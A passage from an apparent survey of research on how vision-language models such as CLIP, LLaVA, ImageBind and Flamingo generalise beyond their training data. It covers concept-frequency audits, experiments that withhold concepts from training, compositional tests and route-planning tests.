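These models were weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the result might not hold for better ones. Fang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on 15 million captioned images. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it with class labels found by searching the captions for class names. This network was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP's method, though its training involved no language model. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training images. Captions helped indirectly, by letting developers use diverse images without labelling them.

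*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) disagrees, citing evidence that models trained on captions can outperform models trained on images alone if the dataset is large and the captions are descriptive and consistent. But that evidence comes from transfer learning, in which a model gets further training on the new task, so it doesn't contradict a finding about zero-shot robustness. Even if Fang and colleagues are right, "diverse" only vaguely describes what the training data need to contain.

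### How often a concept appears

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used counts to study this question in 34 models, 10 of them CLIP models and 24 text-to-image generators. The models' training data came from five datasets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. The researchers collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets: 17 for classification, two for matching images with captions, and eight for image generation. Most of the concepts were objects, such as goldfish, but some were scenes or actions, such as brushing teeth.

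To find a concept in the captions, they reduced words to their dictionary forms and searched an index. For a concept of several words, they looked for captions that contained all the words. To find concepts in the images, they used RAM++, a model that tags pictures from a list of descriptions. They then counted only the pairs in which the concept appeared in both the caption and the image. They needed both checks because captions often don't describe their pictures. Depending on the training set, the caption and image had no listed concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs.

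In all 16 of their main comparisons, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{number of training pairs})$$

Under such a law, each equal gain in accuracy takes more training images than the last. As an invented example, suppose that a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after 100 training images, and that each tenfold increase in images adds 10 percentage points. Raising accuracy to 50% takes 900 more images, the next 10 points take another 9,000, and reaching 80% takes a million images in all.

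Finding 900 extra pictures of one rare bird may be easy, but if they have to come from collecting more of the web at random, the whole collection must grow tenfold each time the number of bird pictures does, from 400 million pairs to 4 billion and then 40 billion. Choosing another web collection helps little, because Udandarao and colleagues found that the same concepts tend to be rare in all of them, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between the frequencies in different training sets. More than two-thirds of the concepts made up an almost negligible share of the data. Feldman argued that memorisation can be useful when data has a long tail of rare cases like this.

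Common concepts also tend to have more training images that closely resemble the test images, and this resemblance, rather than frequency, could explain their higher accuracy. The first of two control experiments therefore used LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without most of its duplicates, and removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets. Models trained on the rest were much less accurate, but their accuracy still rose with the logarithm of frequency. The same trend appeared in the second experiment, which used 30 million pairs of machine-generated images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts.

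Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The test, named "Let It Wag!" after the long tail, contains 130,000 web images whose labels they checked by hand. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. However, among the higher-capacity models, each additional point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 additional points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for the better models.

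They conclude that these models don't show "zero-shot" generalisation. They use the term more strictly than CLIP's developers did, to mean recognising concepts missing from the training data. A model that correctly labels a new photograph of a familiar species still generalises in the ordinary sense. The audit weakens the stronger claim that web-scale training lets a model recognise almost anything.

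The straight lines also hide a lot of variation, because each point averages many concepts. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) plotted ImageNet's classes in 25 groups of 40. Some groups did not fit the line, and even some very common classes had low accuracy. The paper also offers a way to reduce the law's effect, by showing the model rare concepts more often during training. A model trained this way did better on rare concepts than a standard one that saw twice as many samples, and almost as well on common ones.

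### Removing lookalikes and removing a whole style

A concept count doesn't show whether the training images resemble the test images. CLIP might do well on sketches only because its training data contains nearly identical ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by removing images from LAION-200M and retraining CLIP.

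They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine between their embeddings from a CLIP encoder. CLIP was more accurate on images that were more similar to its training data. On ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings, it recognised 35% of the drawings whose closest training image was quite different (a similarity of 0.38), and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data. About 3.1% of the drawings had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

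To make the comparison with ImageNet fair, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the closest picture in ImageNet's training set to each test drawing and deleted every LAION image that was closer still. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images, but CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.21% to 44.78%. An ImageNet-trained model that did equally well on ImageNet would get about 14% on the drawings. The researchers concluded that close lookalikes explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

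They noted a gap in this argument, however. If the test included a sketch of a dog, for example, they removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but left in sketches of cats and chairs. The model could still have learned from those what sketches look like.

A year later, a partly overlapping team set out to close the gap by removing the whole style (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural (mostly photographs), as renditions (drawings, paintings, clip art and the like), or as ambiguous. They used most of these labels to train classifiers, which then sorted the rest of LAION-200M and kept only images classified with high confidence. This produced one set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions. The classifiers also showed that the earlier pruning,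 which removed lookalikes for six test sets, had changed little. Renditions made up at least 7.90% of LAION-200M before the pruning and at least 6.40% after it.

The team then trained CLIP on the natural images alone and compared it with a CLIP model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M. They had also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The two models did about equally well on natural test images, but on most rendition tests the model trained only on natural images was only around 0.4 times as accurate as the other. This ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

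| Study | Training images | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 201 million from LAION and ImageNet | Sketches | 50.21% |
| 2023 | The same, without 8.3 million close lookalikes | Sketches | 44.78% |
| 2024 | 57 million random LAION images | Renditions | 39.58% |
| 2024 | 57 million natural images | Renditions | 17.81% |
| 2024 | 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | Renditions | 40.78% |

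The two studies got different results because they removed different images from the training data. CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog without having trained on that sketch or one much like it, but it does much worse if it has trained on hardly any sketches of any subject. The last row of the table supports this reading, since replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely affected accuracy on photographs.

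Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore describe CLIP's apparent generalisation to new styles as largely an illusion. They seem right about the size of the effect, but 17.81% is still far above chance in tests with hundreds of possible labels. Models that started with more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. However, the classifiers were set to be right in 98% of cases, so about a million of the 57 million images would be wrongly sorted. Some of these may be renditions, so a model trained on photographs alone might do even worse.

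### New combinations of familiar things

No training set can contain every pair of objects. A list of 4,000 concepts has about 8 million pairs, and covering them all at 1,000 images per pair would take about 8 billion images. A model that had to learn each pair separately would therefore fail often, while one that could combine what it knew about each object would need far less data. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives mixed evidence about which description better fits real models.

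Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report the more favourable result in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They selected items from two standard collections of captioned photographs whose objects had each appeared in the training data, but never all together in one training pair. CLIP found the right photograph for a caption about as well with these new combinations as with familiar ones. It did slightly worse with the new combinations when finding the right caption for a photograph.

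How often each object appeared in the training data predicted how well CLIP handled the new combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues averaged the objects' frequencies with the geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product. If one object occurs in a million training pairs and the other in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, whereas the ordinary average is about 500,000. A rare object therefore greatly lowers the predicted success, and it did limit how well CLIP handled the combination.

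The test is easier than it sounds. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a combination as new if its objects had never all occurred together, so a photograph of a man, a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a kite can be new even if every pair of these objects is common. Between 89% and 98% of the items in the second task were new by this standard. A model may also find the right photograph by detecting only its most unusual object.

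In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) found that models do clearly worse on unusual pairs of words. They measured how unusual a pair is with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words share a caption than chance would predict. Huh and colleagues derived the same quantity for contrastive learners. PMI corrects for the frequency of each word, so it can show whether the pairing itself matters.

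Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each with one object from an ImageNet class and one other thing, and asked CLIP to name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Since image generators may draw unusual pairs badly, they also pasted small pictures of other objects into real ImageNet photographs, and found a gap of 10 points. Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs cut that gap to 1 point, but did little to weaken the link between PMI and accuracy on the generated pictures. Larger encoders narrowed the gap on generated pictures only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

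The penalty also appeared in LLaVA-1.5, a later version of LLaVA, with a gap of 15 points on open-ended questions about images. Qu and Xie also found that the model answered "yes" more often when the things in a question commonly occur together. This would be overgeneralisation if the model relied on the usual pairing instead of the picture, but "yes" was the right answer to these questions, so the model may also have been better at recognising familiar pairs.

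The two findings are compatible. CLIP can often handle combinations missing from its training data, as Wiedemer and colleagues found, and still do somewhat worse when the objects seldom appear together. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, likewise found that CLIP's performance on new combinations was above chance but imperfect. In their controlled experiments, more varied combinations helped, but more data alone did not. New pairings of an object with a style can be harder. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that models sometimes do worse on sketches of dogs, for example, when the training data include sketches of other things than when they include no sketches at all.

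### What captions leave out

A caption usually names the objects in a picture but often leaves out their number and positions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) calls this reporting bias. Someone posting a photograph writes "at the game today!" rather than "37 people standing behind a field", because readers rarely need the number. Kamath and colleagues searched three training sets for words about counting, position, time and negation, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described something visible.

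Counting words appeared in 8.8% of the captions in LAION-2B, a larger dataset related to LAION-400M, but the hand check lowered the estimate of real counting to 1.7%. It lowered the estimate for position from 0.3% to 0.1%. CLIP models trained on LAION data scored close to chance on position (26% to 31%, with chance at 25%) and below chance on captions with "not", a word they tended to ignore. They did better at counting, scoring 43% to 64% where chance was 11%, though the pictures in that test came from LAION. Using larger models and more data did not improve scores on position or time, and improved counting only slowly.

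Molmo, an open vision-language model whose developers asked annotators to mention counts, had 16.8% real counting in its training text and scored 77.5% to 83.8%. More counting text doesn't always go with a higher score, however. LLaVA-1.5 had 6.0%, more than three times as much as LAION, but scored 47% to 49%, less than the larger CLIP models. The comparison is loose, because the question formats differed and LLaVA's machine-written training text often contained wrong counts. It still shows that the amount of relevant text is only one of several influences on the score. For the five-legged dog, the audit supports the suspicion that web captions teach very little about leg counts, because few captions count anything visible.

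### Why a count is not an explanation

A correlation between frequency and accuracy doesn't prove that frequency causes accuracy, because rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. A wormsnake looks much like other small brown snakes, while few things look like a pizza, so a model might recognise wormsnakes less accurately even if it had trained on equal numbers of pictures of each. Udandarao and colleagues removed lookalikes, which eliminates a different alternative explanation but not this one.

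Changing the training data and retraining the model gives stronger evidence. The 2024 study tested the effect of style this way, and experiments that showed models rare concepts more often tested the effect of frequency. Kamath and colleagues ran a small test for counting, in which they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 twice, on 26,000 examples each time. The model scored 50.7% when 6.9% of the examples involved counting and 54.4% when 39% did, so more relevant data helped, but by less than 4 points.

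The counts are noisy. A search for "crane" finds both birds and building machinery, and a search for captions that contain "sports" and "car" also finds a car park at a sports centre. Captions also leave out much of what is in a picture. Image taggers can correct for this, but they are trained models too, and may be least reliable on the rare concepts that matter most here. Random errors usually weaken a correlation, so the true link could be stronger than the measured one, but errors that depend on rarity could distort it in either direction. The fitted lines also cannot predict accuracy on a concept that is absent from the training data, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

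Outsiders cannot count what is in the training data of GPT-4 and its successors, because the data are secret. Kamath and colleagues tested closed models from 2024, and several scored above 90% on position, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether this came from better data, more data or something else. Researchers sometimes use counts from another source instead. Qu and Xie took their counts from LAION-400M and applied them to a LLaVA model whose image encoder OpenAI had trained on undisclosed data. The correlation looked almost the same, which makes sense if all large web collections have similar long tails. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses a less direct substitute, the frequency of emotion words in the language at large. It reports significant correlations with the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, in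 both English and Chinese. Using such substitutes means assuming that a company's data resemble the public web. That assumption becomes less reliable as a developer adds more licensed, machine-generated or specially labelled material, and outsiders don't know how much of it there is.

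## Training experiments that withhold a concept or a pairing

An audit can only estimate what a model's training data contain, but researchers who train the model themselves can choose the data. For example, they can remove every zebra from a set of captioned images, train one model on the rest and another on the full set, and test both on the same pictures of zebras. If only the model trained on the full set recognises the zebras, the missing training examples are almost certainly the reason. The audits are harder to interpret because they compare different concepts, and a wormsnake might be harder to recognise than a pizza however often each appeared in the training data.

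Training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers usually work with small models, or take a trained vision encoder and a trained language model and train only the connector between them. In the second case, a withheld concept such as the zebra is missing from the connector's training but not from the earlier training of the other two parts. Filters also miss some examples of the concept, and even a few can change the result.

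### Matching sound to text without any pairs of the two

Girdhar and colleagues withheld a pairing rather than a concept, since they never trained ImageBind on sound paired with text. Images linked the two, for example connecting the sound of a barking dog to text describing it.

ImageBind uses frozen image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, which had already learned from billions of captioned images to give pictures of dogs and the words "a dog" similar embeddings. Its audio encoder was trained on about two million ten-second YouTube videos, without their labels. Each training example paired frames from a two-second clip with the clip's sound, converted to a spectrogram, an image of how strong each pitch is over time. Because the image encoder was frozen, training could match each sound to its own frames only by changing the audio encoder. Barking usually occurs in videos that show dogs, so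 the embeddings of barks ended up near those of dog pictures, and therefore nearer to "a dog" than to "rain".

Zero-shot classification only requires the bark's embedding to be closer to "a dog" than to the other labels. The two may still be far apart, as the modality gap would suggest.

The main test was ESC-50, a set of 2,000 short recordings in 50 classes. ImageBind chose the right class for 66.9% of them, where guessing would get less than 3%. AudioCLIP, an earlier model that, unlike ImageBind, was trained on sounds paired with the names of their classes, scored 68.6%, and the best specialised model scored 97.0%. On VGGSound, which has 309 classes, ImageBind scored 27.8% and the best specialised model 52.5%. Another test used written descriptions to search the 1,045 recordings in the Clotho collection. ImageBind ranked the right recording first 6.0% of the time, compared with 3.0% for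 a model trained on automatically collected pairs of sound and text and 12.6% for a model trained on human descriptions. On a second collection, AudioCaps, ImageBind scored 9.3% and the model trained on automatically collected pairs 8.7%, but some of the clips may have been in ImageBind's training data, because they come from the same source as its training videos.

Results for other modalities were mixed. From motion-sensor readings alone, ImageBind picked the right activity out of 108 in 25.0% of cases, compared with 0.9% by chance. From thermal images, it distinguished people from background only 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The thermal training images all showed outdoor street scenes and the depth images all showed indoor scenes, so it is unknown how well these encoders work in other settings.

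These results show that a model can fill in a missing pairing, but much of the success depends on OpenCLIP, which provides the only link between text and the shared space. Girdhar and colleagues also replaced CLIP's image encoder with one trained on ImageNet's class labels, and trained a new text encoder to match it. This version scored 25.0% on ESC-50, while a small version built on CLIP scored 56.7% on part of the same test. The gap is only a rough guide, because other details of the training may have differed. The link between sound and image also seems coarse. When the sound no longer lined up in time with the frames, the small version's accuracy fell by just one point, to 55.7%. Matching the general topic of the scene was apparently enough, at least for a test that measures only whether the model identifies the topic.

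### When a linear map from vision to language can exist

ImageBind's bridge between modalities depends on how well images and text already match. Gideoni and colleagues worked out what a perfect match would require, measured how far real models fall short of one, and tested a consequence by withholding concepts from training.

Their theory concerns linear connectors such as the matrix in the original LLaVA. Suppose that each concept i has a vision embedding v_i, which can be the average over many pictures, and a language embedding w_i. A linear map that sends every v_i to its w_i exists exactly when, for all choices of numbers a_i,

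$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0$$

For example, suppose the vision embedding of a zebra equals that of a horse plus that of stripes. A linear connector preserves sums, so once training has fixed where it maps "horse" and "stripes", it has also fixed where it maps "zebra". If the language model's embedding of "zebra" is there, the connector handles zebras without ever training on one. Otherwise, no linear connector can get all three right.

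Two models can contain the same analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", even if no linear map turns the first model's embeddings into the second's. Gideoni and colleagues give a small example. Let four concepts A, B, C and D have the embeddings 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2) in the other. The analogy "A is to B as C is to D" holds in both models, because the step from A to B equals the step from C to D. That step is 1 in the first model and (1, 0) in the second. But a linear map that sends 1 to (1, 1) must send 4 to (4, 4), and D is at (4, 2). Adding a constant to the map wouldn't help, because the steps from A to B and from B to C are equal in the first model but not in the second. The second number represents information that only one model has, such as the lighting in a photograph. A linear map does exist in the opposite direction, since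 it only has to drop the second number.

If every pair of concepts has the same dot product in both models, a linear map that preserves all distances connects them. This stricter condition would require, for example, "cat" and "dog" to be exactly as similar in text as they are in pictures.

To test how closely this holds, Gideoni and colleagues used COCO, a standard collection of photographs with five captions each. The image embeddings of a street with red double-decker buses and an old building at night had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the similarity of their captions was only 0.44. Two photographs of small birds on branches had almost identical captions (0.97) but unrelated image embeddings (−0.06). For about 2% of pairs, the image and caption similarities differed by more than 0.4.

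They then took the root-mean-square difference between two models' similarities over the whole collection. It was 0.05 for two text models. Compared with that, it was 1.3 times as large for two vision models, 3.3 times as large for a vision model and a text model, and 2.9 times as large for CLIP's image and text encoders, even though contrastive learning had trained those encoders to match. ImageBind used a larger, related CLIP model, so its bridge probably has a similar mismatch.

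The threefold gap should be interpreted with care because the comparison is with closely related models. The two text models were two sizes of one family, as were the two vision models. Also, the difference between an ordinary vision model and CLIP's vision encoder was 10.9 times as large as the difference between the text models, even though the ordinary model and CLIP's encoder both process images. CLIP's embeddings lie in a narrow cone, which makes all of their similarities high, and this measure counts a constant offset as a mismatch. A large value therefore doesn't always indicate a difference between modalities.

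In a second measurement, Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts from a well-known set of word analogies, covering 15,455 analogies. For each analogy, they computed where the fourth concept should be and checked whether the right one was among the ten nearest to that point. All the text models succeeded more than 75% of the time, and all the vision models less than 45%. The vision models did worse partly because concepts such as "Honduras" or "unreasonable" are hard to show in pictures.

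They conclude from this that no linear map can exist, but the evidence doesn't quite establish that for LLaVA. An analogy that holds in text and fails in vision rules out a linear map from text to vision, while LLaVA's connector maps vision to text. The buses are better evidence about that direction, since the connector would have to map two image embeddings about 16 degrees apart to text embeddings about 64 degrees apart. The condition can also hold for a trivial reason. If there are fewer concepts than numbers in an embedding (768 is a common length), there may be no weighted sum of the vision embeddings that equals zero, and then a linear map can fit any language embeddings. Such a map would be a lookup table with no use for new concepts. The important question is therefore whether a connector works for concepts it wasn't trained on, which has to be tested by experiment.

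### Removing zebras from the paired data

In the largest experiment, Gideoni and colleagues trained three versions of LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, and withheld five different concepts from the image-text data of each. The 15 withheld concepts included zebra, pizza, umbrella, toothbrush and volcano. They replaced the model's usual CLIP encoder, which has already learned from captions, with an encoder trained only to classify ImageNet pictures. The vision encoder could recognise all 15 concepts because they are ImageNet classes, and the language model could still answer questions such as "What is a zebra?" after the training, so only the connection between the two was missing.

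The filter removed every pair whose text named the concept or whose image a CLIP model scored as similar to a phrase naming it, such as "a photo of a zebra". This removed at most 9% of the data. The researchers then tested the models on about 100 new pictures of each concept.

They ran the same experiment on two small models with five concepts. Both joined a frozen vision encoder to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One wrote captions, and the other chose the best text for an image from 1,000 candidates.

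| Model | Detection without the concepts in training | Detection with them | A comparable model trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, choosing a text | 3.8% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| Small, writing captions | 1.2% | 84.0% | 87.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.5% | 87.3% | 95.3% |

The errors were often close to the right answer. LLaVA described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe" and a pizza as a round pie with a crust. Information about the stripes evidently passed through the connector, but the model used the name of a different animal, which its paired data did include. This is overgeneralisation as defined here, since the model applied "giraffe" to an animal that isn't one.

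More flexible connectors did not solve the problem. In the small captioning model, detection was 1.2% with a linear connector, 2.0% with a two-layer network and 2.2% with an attention layer. Gideoni and colleagues argue that this is expected if the modalities contain different information. For example, the caption "green" for a plain green picture leaves out the shade, so no connector can recover the shade from it.

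It is less clear why LLaVA did so much better than the small models. Guessing from context, such as expecting a toothbrush in a bathroom, doesn't explain much, because LLaVA still detected 19.6% of the withheld concepts when asked to name only the main object in a few words. Leakage is a more serious possibility. An early version of the filter removed "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 pairs that slipped through made the model detect toothbrushes much more often. When the researchers made the image filter stricter, accuracy on the withheld concepts fell by about half, though the stricter filter also removed more images that only resemble the concept, which may account for some of the fall. The experiment therefore can't show whether scale helps with unseen concepts or larger models just learn more from a few leaked examples.

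Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the same mismatch contributes to familiar failures such as miscounting legs. They trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their vision encoders, which all had the same architecture, and measured how well each encoder's nearest neighbours agreed with those of the language model. Models with more agreement did better on four tests known for exposing failures, one of which uses the altered pictures from Vo and colleagues. Agreement had almost no correlation with scores on two tests that mainly require reasoning. They take this as a sign that the better encoders weren't simply better at everything.

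That inference is weaker than the one from the withholding experiment. Other people had fine-tuned 26 of the 37 encoders for special purposes, such as detecting watermarks or reading chest X-rays, and this may have damaged both their general vision and their agreement with language. The reasoning tests are a good control only if a better encoder could have raised the scores on them. If all 37 models lacked the necessary reasoning, the correlation would be near zero anyway. The paper acknowledges that most of its evidence for the link with known failures is circumstantial, and that it doesn't show that repairing the mismatch would prevent those failures.

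### Withholding only the word for a category

An earlier 2026 study, *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) also trained only a connector between a frozen vision encoder and a frozen language model. The encoder, DINOv2, had learned from images without text or labels. The language models were small Qwen3 models from Alibaba, mostly with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters.

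The training data paired photographs with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a crow in this image?" The photographs showed 1,216 specific categories, such as crows and parrots, which belonged to 53 broad ones, such as birds and vehicles. Xu and colleagues kept all the specific categories and removed some or all of the questions about the broad ones. In some runs they removed "bird" questions for parrots but not for crows, and in others they removed them for all birds. In the strictest version they removed all 53 broad labels, so the connector never trained on a picture paired with the word "bird".

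Even then, the models answered questions about birds in new photographs with accuracy well above chance. Xu and colleagues scored them by macro F1, which here weighs "yes" and "no" answers equally, so a model can't do well by always giving the more common one. The version with an 8-billion-parameter language model scored 78.4, compared with 39.2 for always giving the more common answer. Models whose language part had random parameters learned the specific categories just as reliably, but were close to chance on the broad ones. The knowledge that crows are birds must therefore have come from the language model's training on text.

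The models stopped generalising when the researchers scrambled the pictures across categories, so that "crow" went with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus. The score of the 8-billion-parameter version fell to 50.0, about chance, whereas a model that simply applied the rule "a crow is a bird" would have answered that the kayak pictures contained a bird. When the researchers scrambled the pictures only within a category, so that "crow" went with pictures of penguins, the score was 79.8, as good as with the true labels.

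The difference appears to be visual coherence, or how similar a category's pictures are to one another. Xu and colleagues measured it as the average cosine similarity of the image embeddings within a category, which was 0.27 for the real categories and 0.12 after scrambling across categories. More coherent real categories also had higher scores, while the language model's text knowledge of a category made no detectable difference. In a smaller experiment, they exchanged whole categories, for example by giving the names of birds to pictures of school supplies. The score was 51.5 with the exchange and 57.5 without it, compared with 34.7 by chance. The drop from the exchange was not statistically significant, but with only five pairs of categories, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the result suggests that similarity among a category's pictures matters more than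 whether they show the things named.

### Why the bird succeeds and the zebra fails

The two studies are consistent because they removed different things. To answer that a photograph of a crow contains a bird, a model needs a link from the picture to "crow" and another from "crow" to "bird". In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the connector had trained on the first link and the language model had learned the second from text. ImageBind similarly had trained links from a dog's bark to pictures of dogs and from those pictures to the word "dog". Gideoni and colleagues removed both the pictures of zebras and the word "zebra" from the paired data, which left no trained link from the picture to the name. The connector had to extrapolate from other animals and mostly failed.

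The question formats also differ, and answering "Is there a bird?" is easier than naming an animal unprompted. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of the small models in the zebra experiment picked the right name from a list only 3.8% of the time.

An experiment that combined the two would remove both the pictures of crows and the word "crow", then test whether the model can identify a bird in a photograph of a crow. It might well do so. The "striped giraffe" suggests that a connector can place an unfamiliar animal among similar ones without naming it correctly, and visual coherence would help it to do this. Neither study settles the question. Xu and colleagues also caution that they used small models and a simplified task. They tried to extend the method to spatial relations by testing whether a model could learn "above" from examples of "below", but their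 models failed to learn even the relation in the training data.

### Withholding larger maps and longer routes

Researchers can withhold part of a range instead of a concept. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, did this with FrozenLake, a game in which a player must cross a square grid to reach a treasure without stepping into a lake. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 maps from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 squares, and tested it on new maps of those sizes and on larger maps, up to 10 × 10.

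The same map can be presented as an image, a description in words, a grid of characters, or a list of coordinates for the player, the treasure and the lakes. The researchers also varied the reasoning that the model learned to write before its answer. It could write no reasoning, describe each move in words, write out the updated map after each move, or do both. It could instead write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that lists the squares it has explored and those still to explore, and is guaranteed to find a route if one exists.

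| Map format | Written reasoning | 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 | 7 × 7 to 10 × 10 | 7 × 7 to 10 × 10, distant treasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | 74% | 31% | 1% |
| Image | Words | 80% | 29% | 3% |
| Description | Words | 86% | 58% | 2% |
| Grid | Grid and words | 91% | 59% | 41% |
| Coordinates | None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Coordinates | Words | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Coordinates | Coordinates and words | 95% | 92% | 83% |
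| Coordinates | A* | 98% | 89% | 74% |

The fourth column overstates the models' ability, because the player on a large map may start close enough to the treasure that the route would fit inside a small map. The last column includes only maps where the treasure is at least six rows or columns away, farther than in any training map. Most formats fail almost completely on these maps, including several that scored around 90% within the training range. Accuracy on familiar sizes is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned.

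The formats that held up best combined coordinates with an updated map or a search record at each step. Neuhaus and colleagues conjecture that the updated map helps the model keep track of its position while the words help it choose the next move. The image formats did worst throughout, though the images contained the same information as the text. Some of their errors must come from misreading the map rather than from planning. LatentUM, a newer model built to plan with internal visual representations, dropped even more sharply, from 99% on familiar sizes to 4% on large maps with a distant treasure.

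To separate distance from map size, Neuhaus and colleagues retrained the models with all the training maps placed inside 10 × 10 grids. With coordinates and no written reasoning, accuracy was 71% at familiar distances and close to zero at longer ones. With A*, it was 95% and 62%. For the format with coordinates and words, showing the model every shortest route for each of the same 1,000 maps, instead of a single route, raised accuracy at the longer distances from 55% to 85%.

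Fine-tuning can also make generalisation worse. A 2-billion-parameter model from the later Qwen3.5 family solved 64% of the long-distance maps before any fine-tuning. It solved 26% after training on short distances with coordinates as the written reasoning, and 76% after training with A*. The result also shows a limit of the method, because the researchers controlled the fine-tuning data but not the data Alibaba had used earlier. "Outside the training range" therefore means outside the range of the fine-tuning.

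Results on maps with winding routes cast doubt on whether the A* model had learned the search algorithm itself. Most training maps had a shortest route that needed only one or two of the four directions. On larger maps, the model's accuracy was 48% when the route needed three directions and 17% when it needed all four. It solved 11% of the maps that needed five turns and 1% of those that needed eight. A* itself would solve all of them. Winding routes can require longer searches, which give a model more chances to make a mistake, but that can't be the only problem, since accuracy was just 52% even on small maps that needed four directions.

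Training on another 1,000 maps whose routes needed all four directions raised accuracy on such routes from 17% to 55% on the larger maps. Training instead on maps whose routes needed only three raised it to 33%, so part of what the model learned carried over to routes more complex than its new examples.

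## Testing finished models on unfamiliar images and tasks

Researchers outside OpenAI can test GPT-4 and other finished models on images and tasks that look unlike their probable training data, even though they can't retrain GPT-4 with a category such as zebras left out. These tests measure the full-size model that people use, but the testers have to guess what was unfamiliar to it.

### Flamingo and examples in the prompt

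Alayrac and colleagues tested Flamingo this way in 2022, mostly with few-shot prompts, which gave the model a series of images, each followed by text. For example, a user could supply a picture of two cats with "How many animals? Two", a picture of five sheep with "How many animals? Five", and then a new picture with only the question. Flamingo answers by continuing the text.

At each position in the text, Flamingo's cross-attention layers use only the image that came just before. Earlier images can still affect the answer, because the language model attends to the earlier text, whose vectors already reflect the images next to it. This design lets a prompt contain more images than any training sequence did. Flamingo trained on sequences of at most five images but benefited from prompts with 32 examples.

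Alayrac and colleagues tested Flamingo on 16 tasks, five of which had also guided their design decisions. They compared it with the best systems that other researchers had fine-tuned for each task.

| Task | No image examples | 4 examples | 32 examples | Best fine-tuned system | Its training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 56.3 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 80.2 | 444,000 |
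| Questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 50.6 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 54.4 | 10,000 |
| Questions about videos (iVQA) | 40.7 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 35.4 | 6,000 |
| Captions for photographs (COCO) | 84.3 | 103.2 | 113.8 | 143.3 | 500,000 |

(The caption score measures overlap with captions that people wrote, and it can exceed 100.)

With 32 examples, Flamingo beat the fine-tuned systems on six of the 16 tasks. On three of those six, including iVQA, it was already ahead without any image examples, so image examples can't explain the whole advantage. The "zero-shot" prompts still contained two text-only examples from the task.

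The ability to use examples seems to come largely from web pages that mix text and pictures, as a few-shot prompt does. When Alayrac and colleagues left these pages out of the training data for a small version of Flamingo, its overall score fell from 70.7 to 53.4, more than after any other change to the data. If examples raise a model's score, the model may have learned from them how to do the task, or only how long answers should be and which words are common in them.

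### What the examples contribute

Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, separated the contributions of text and images. They mainly used a 9-billion-parameter version of IDEFICS, an open model that performs comparably to Flamingo. They gave it 16 examples and removed or replaced one part of them at a time.

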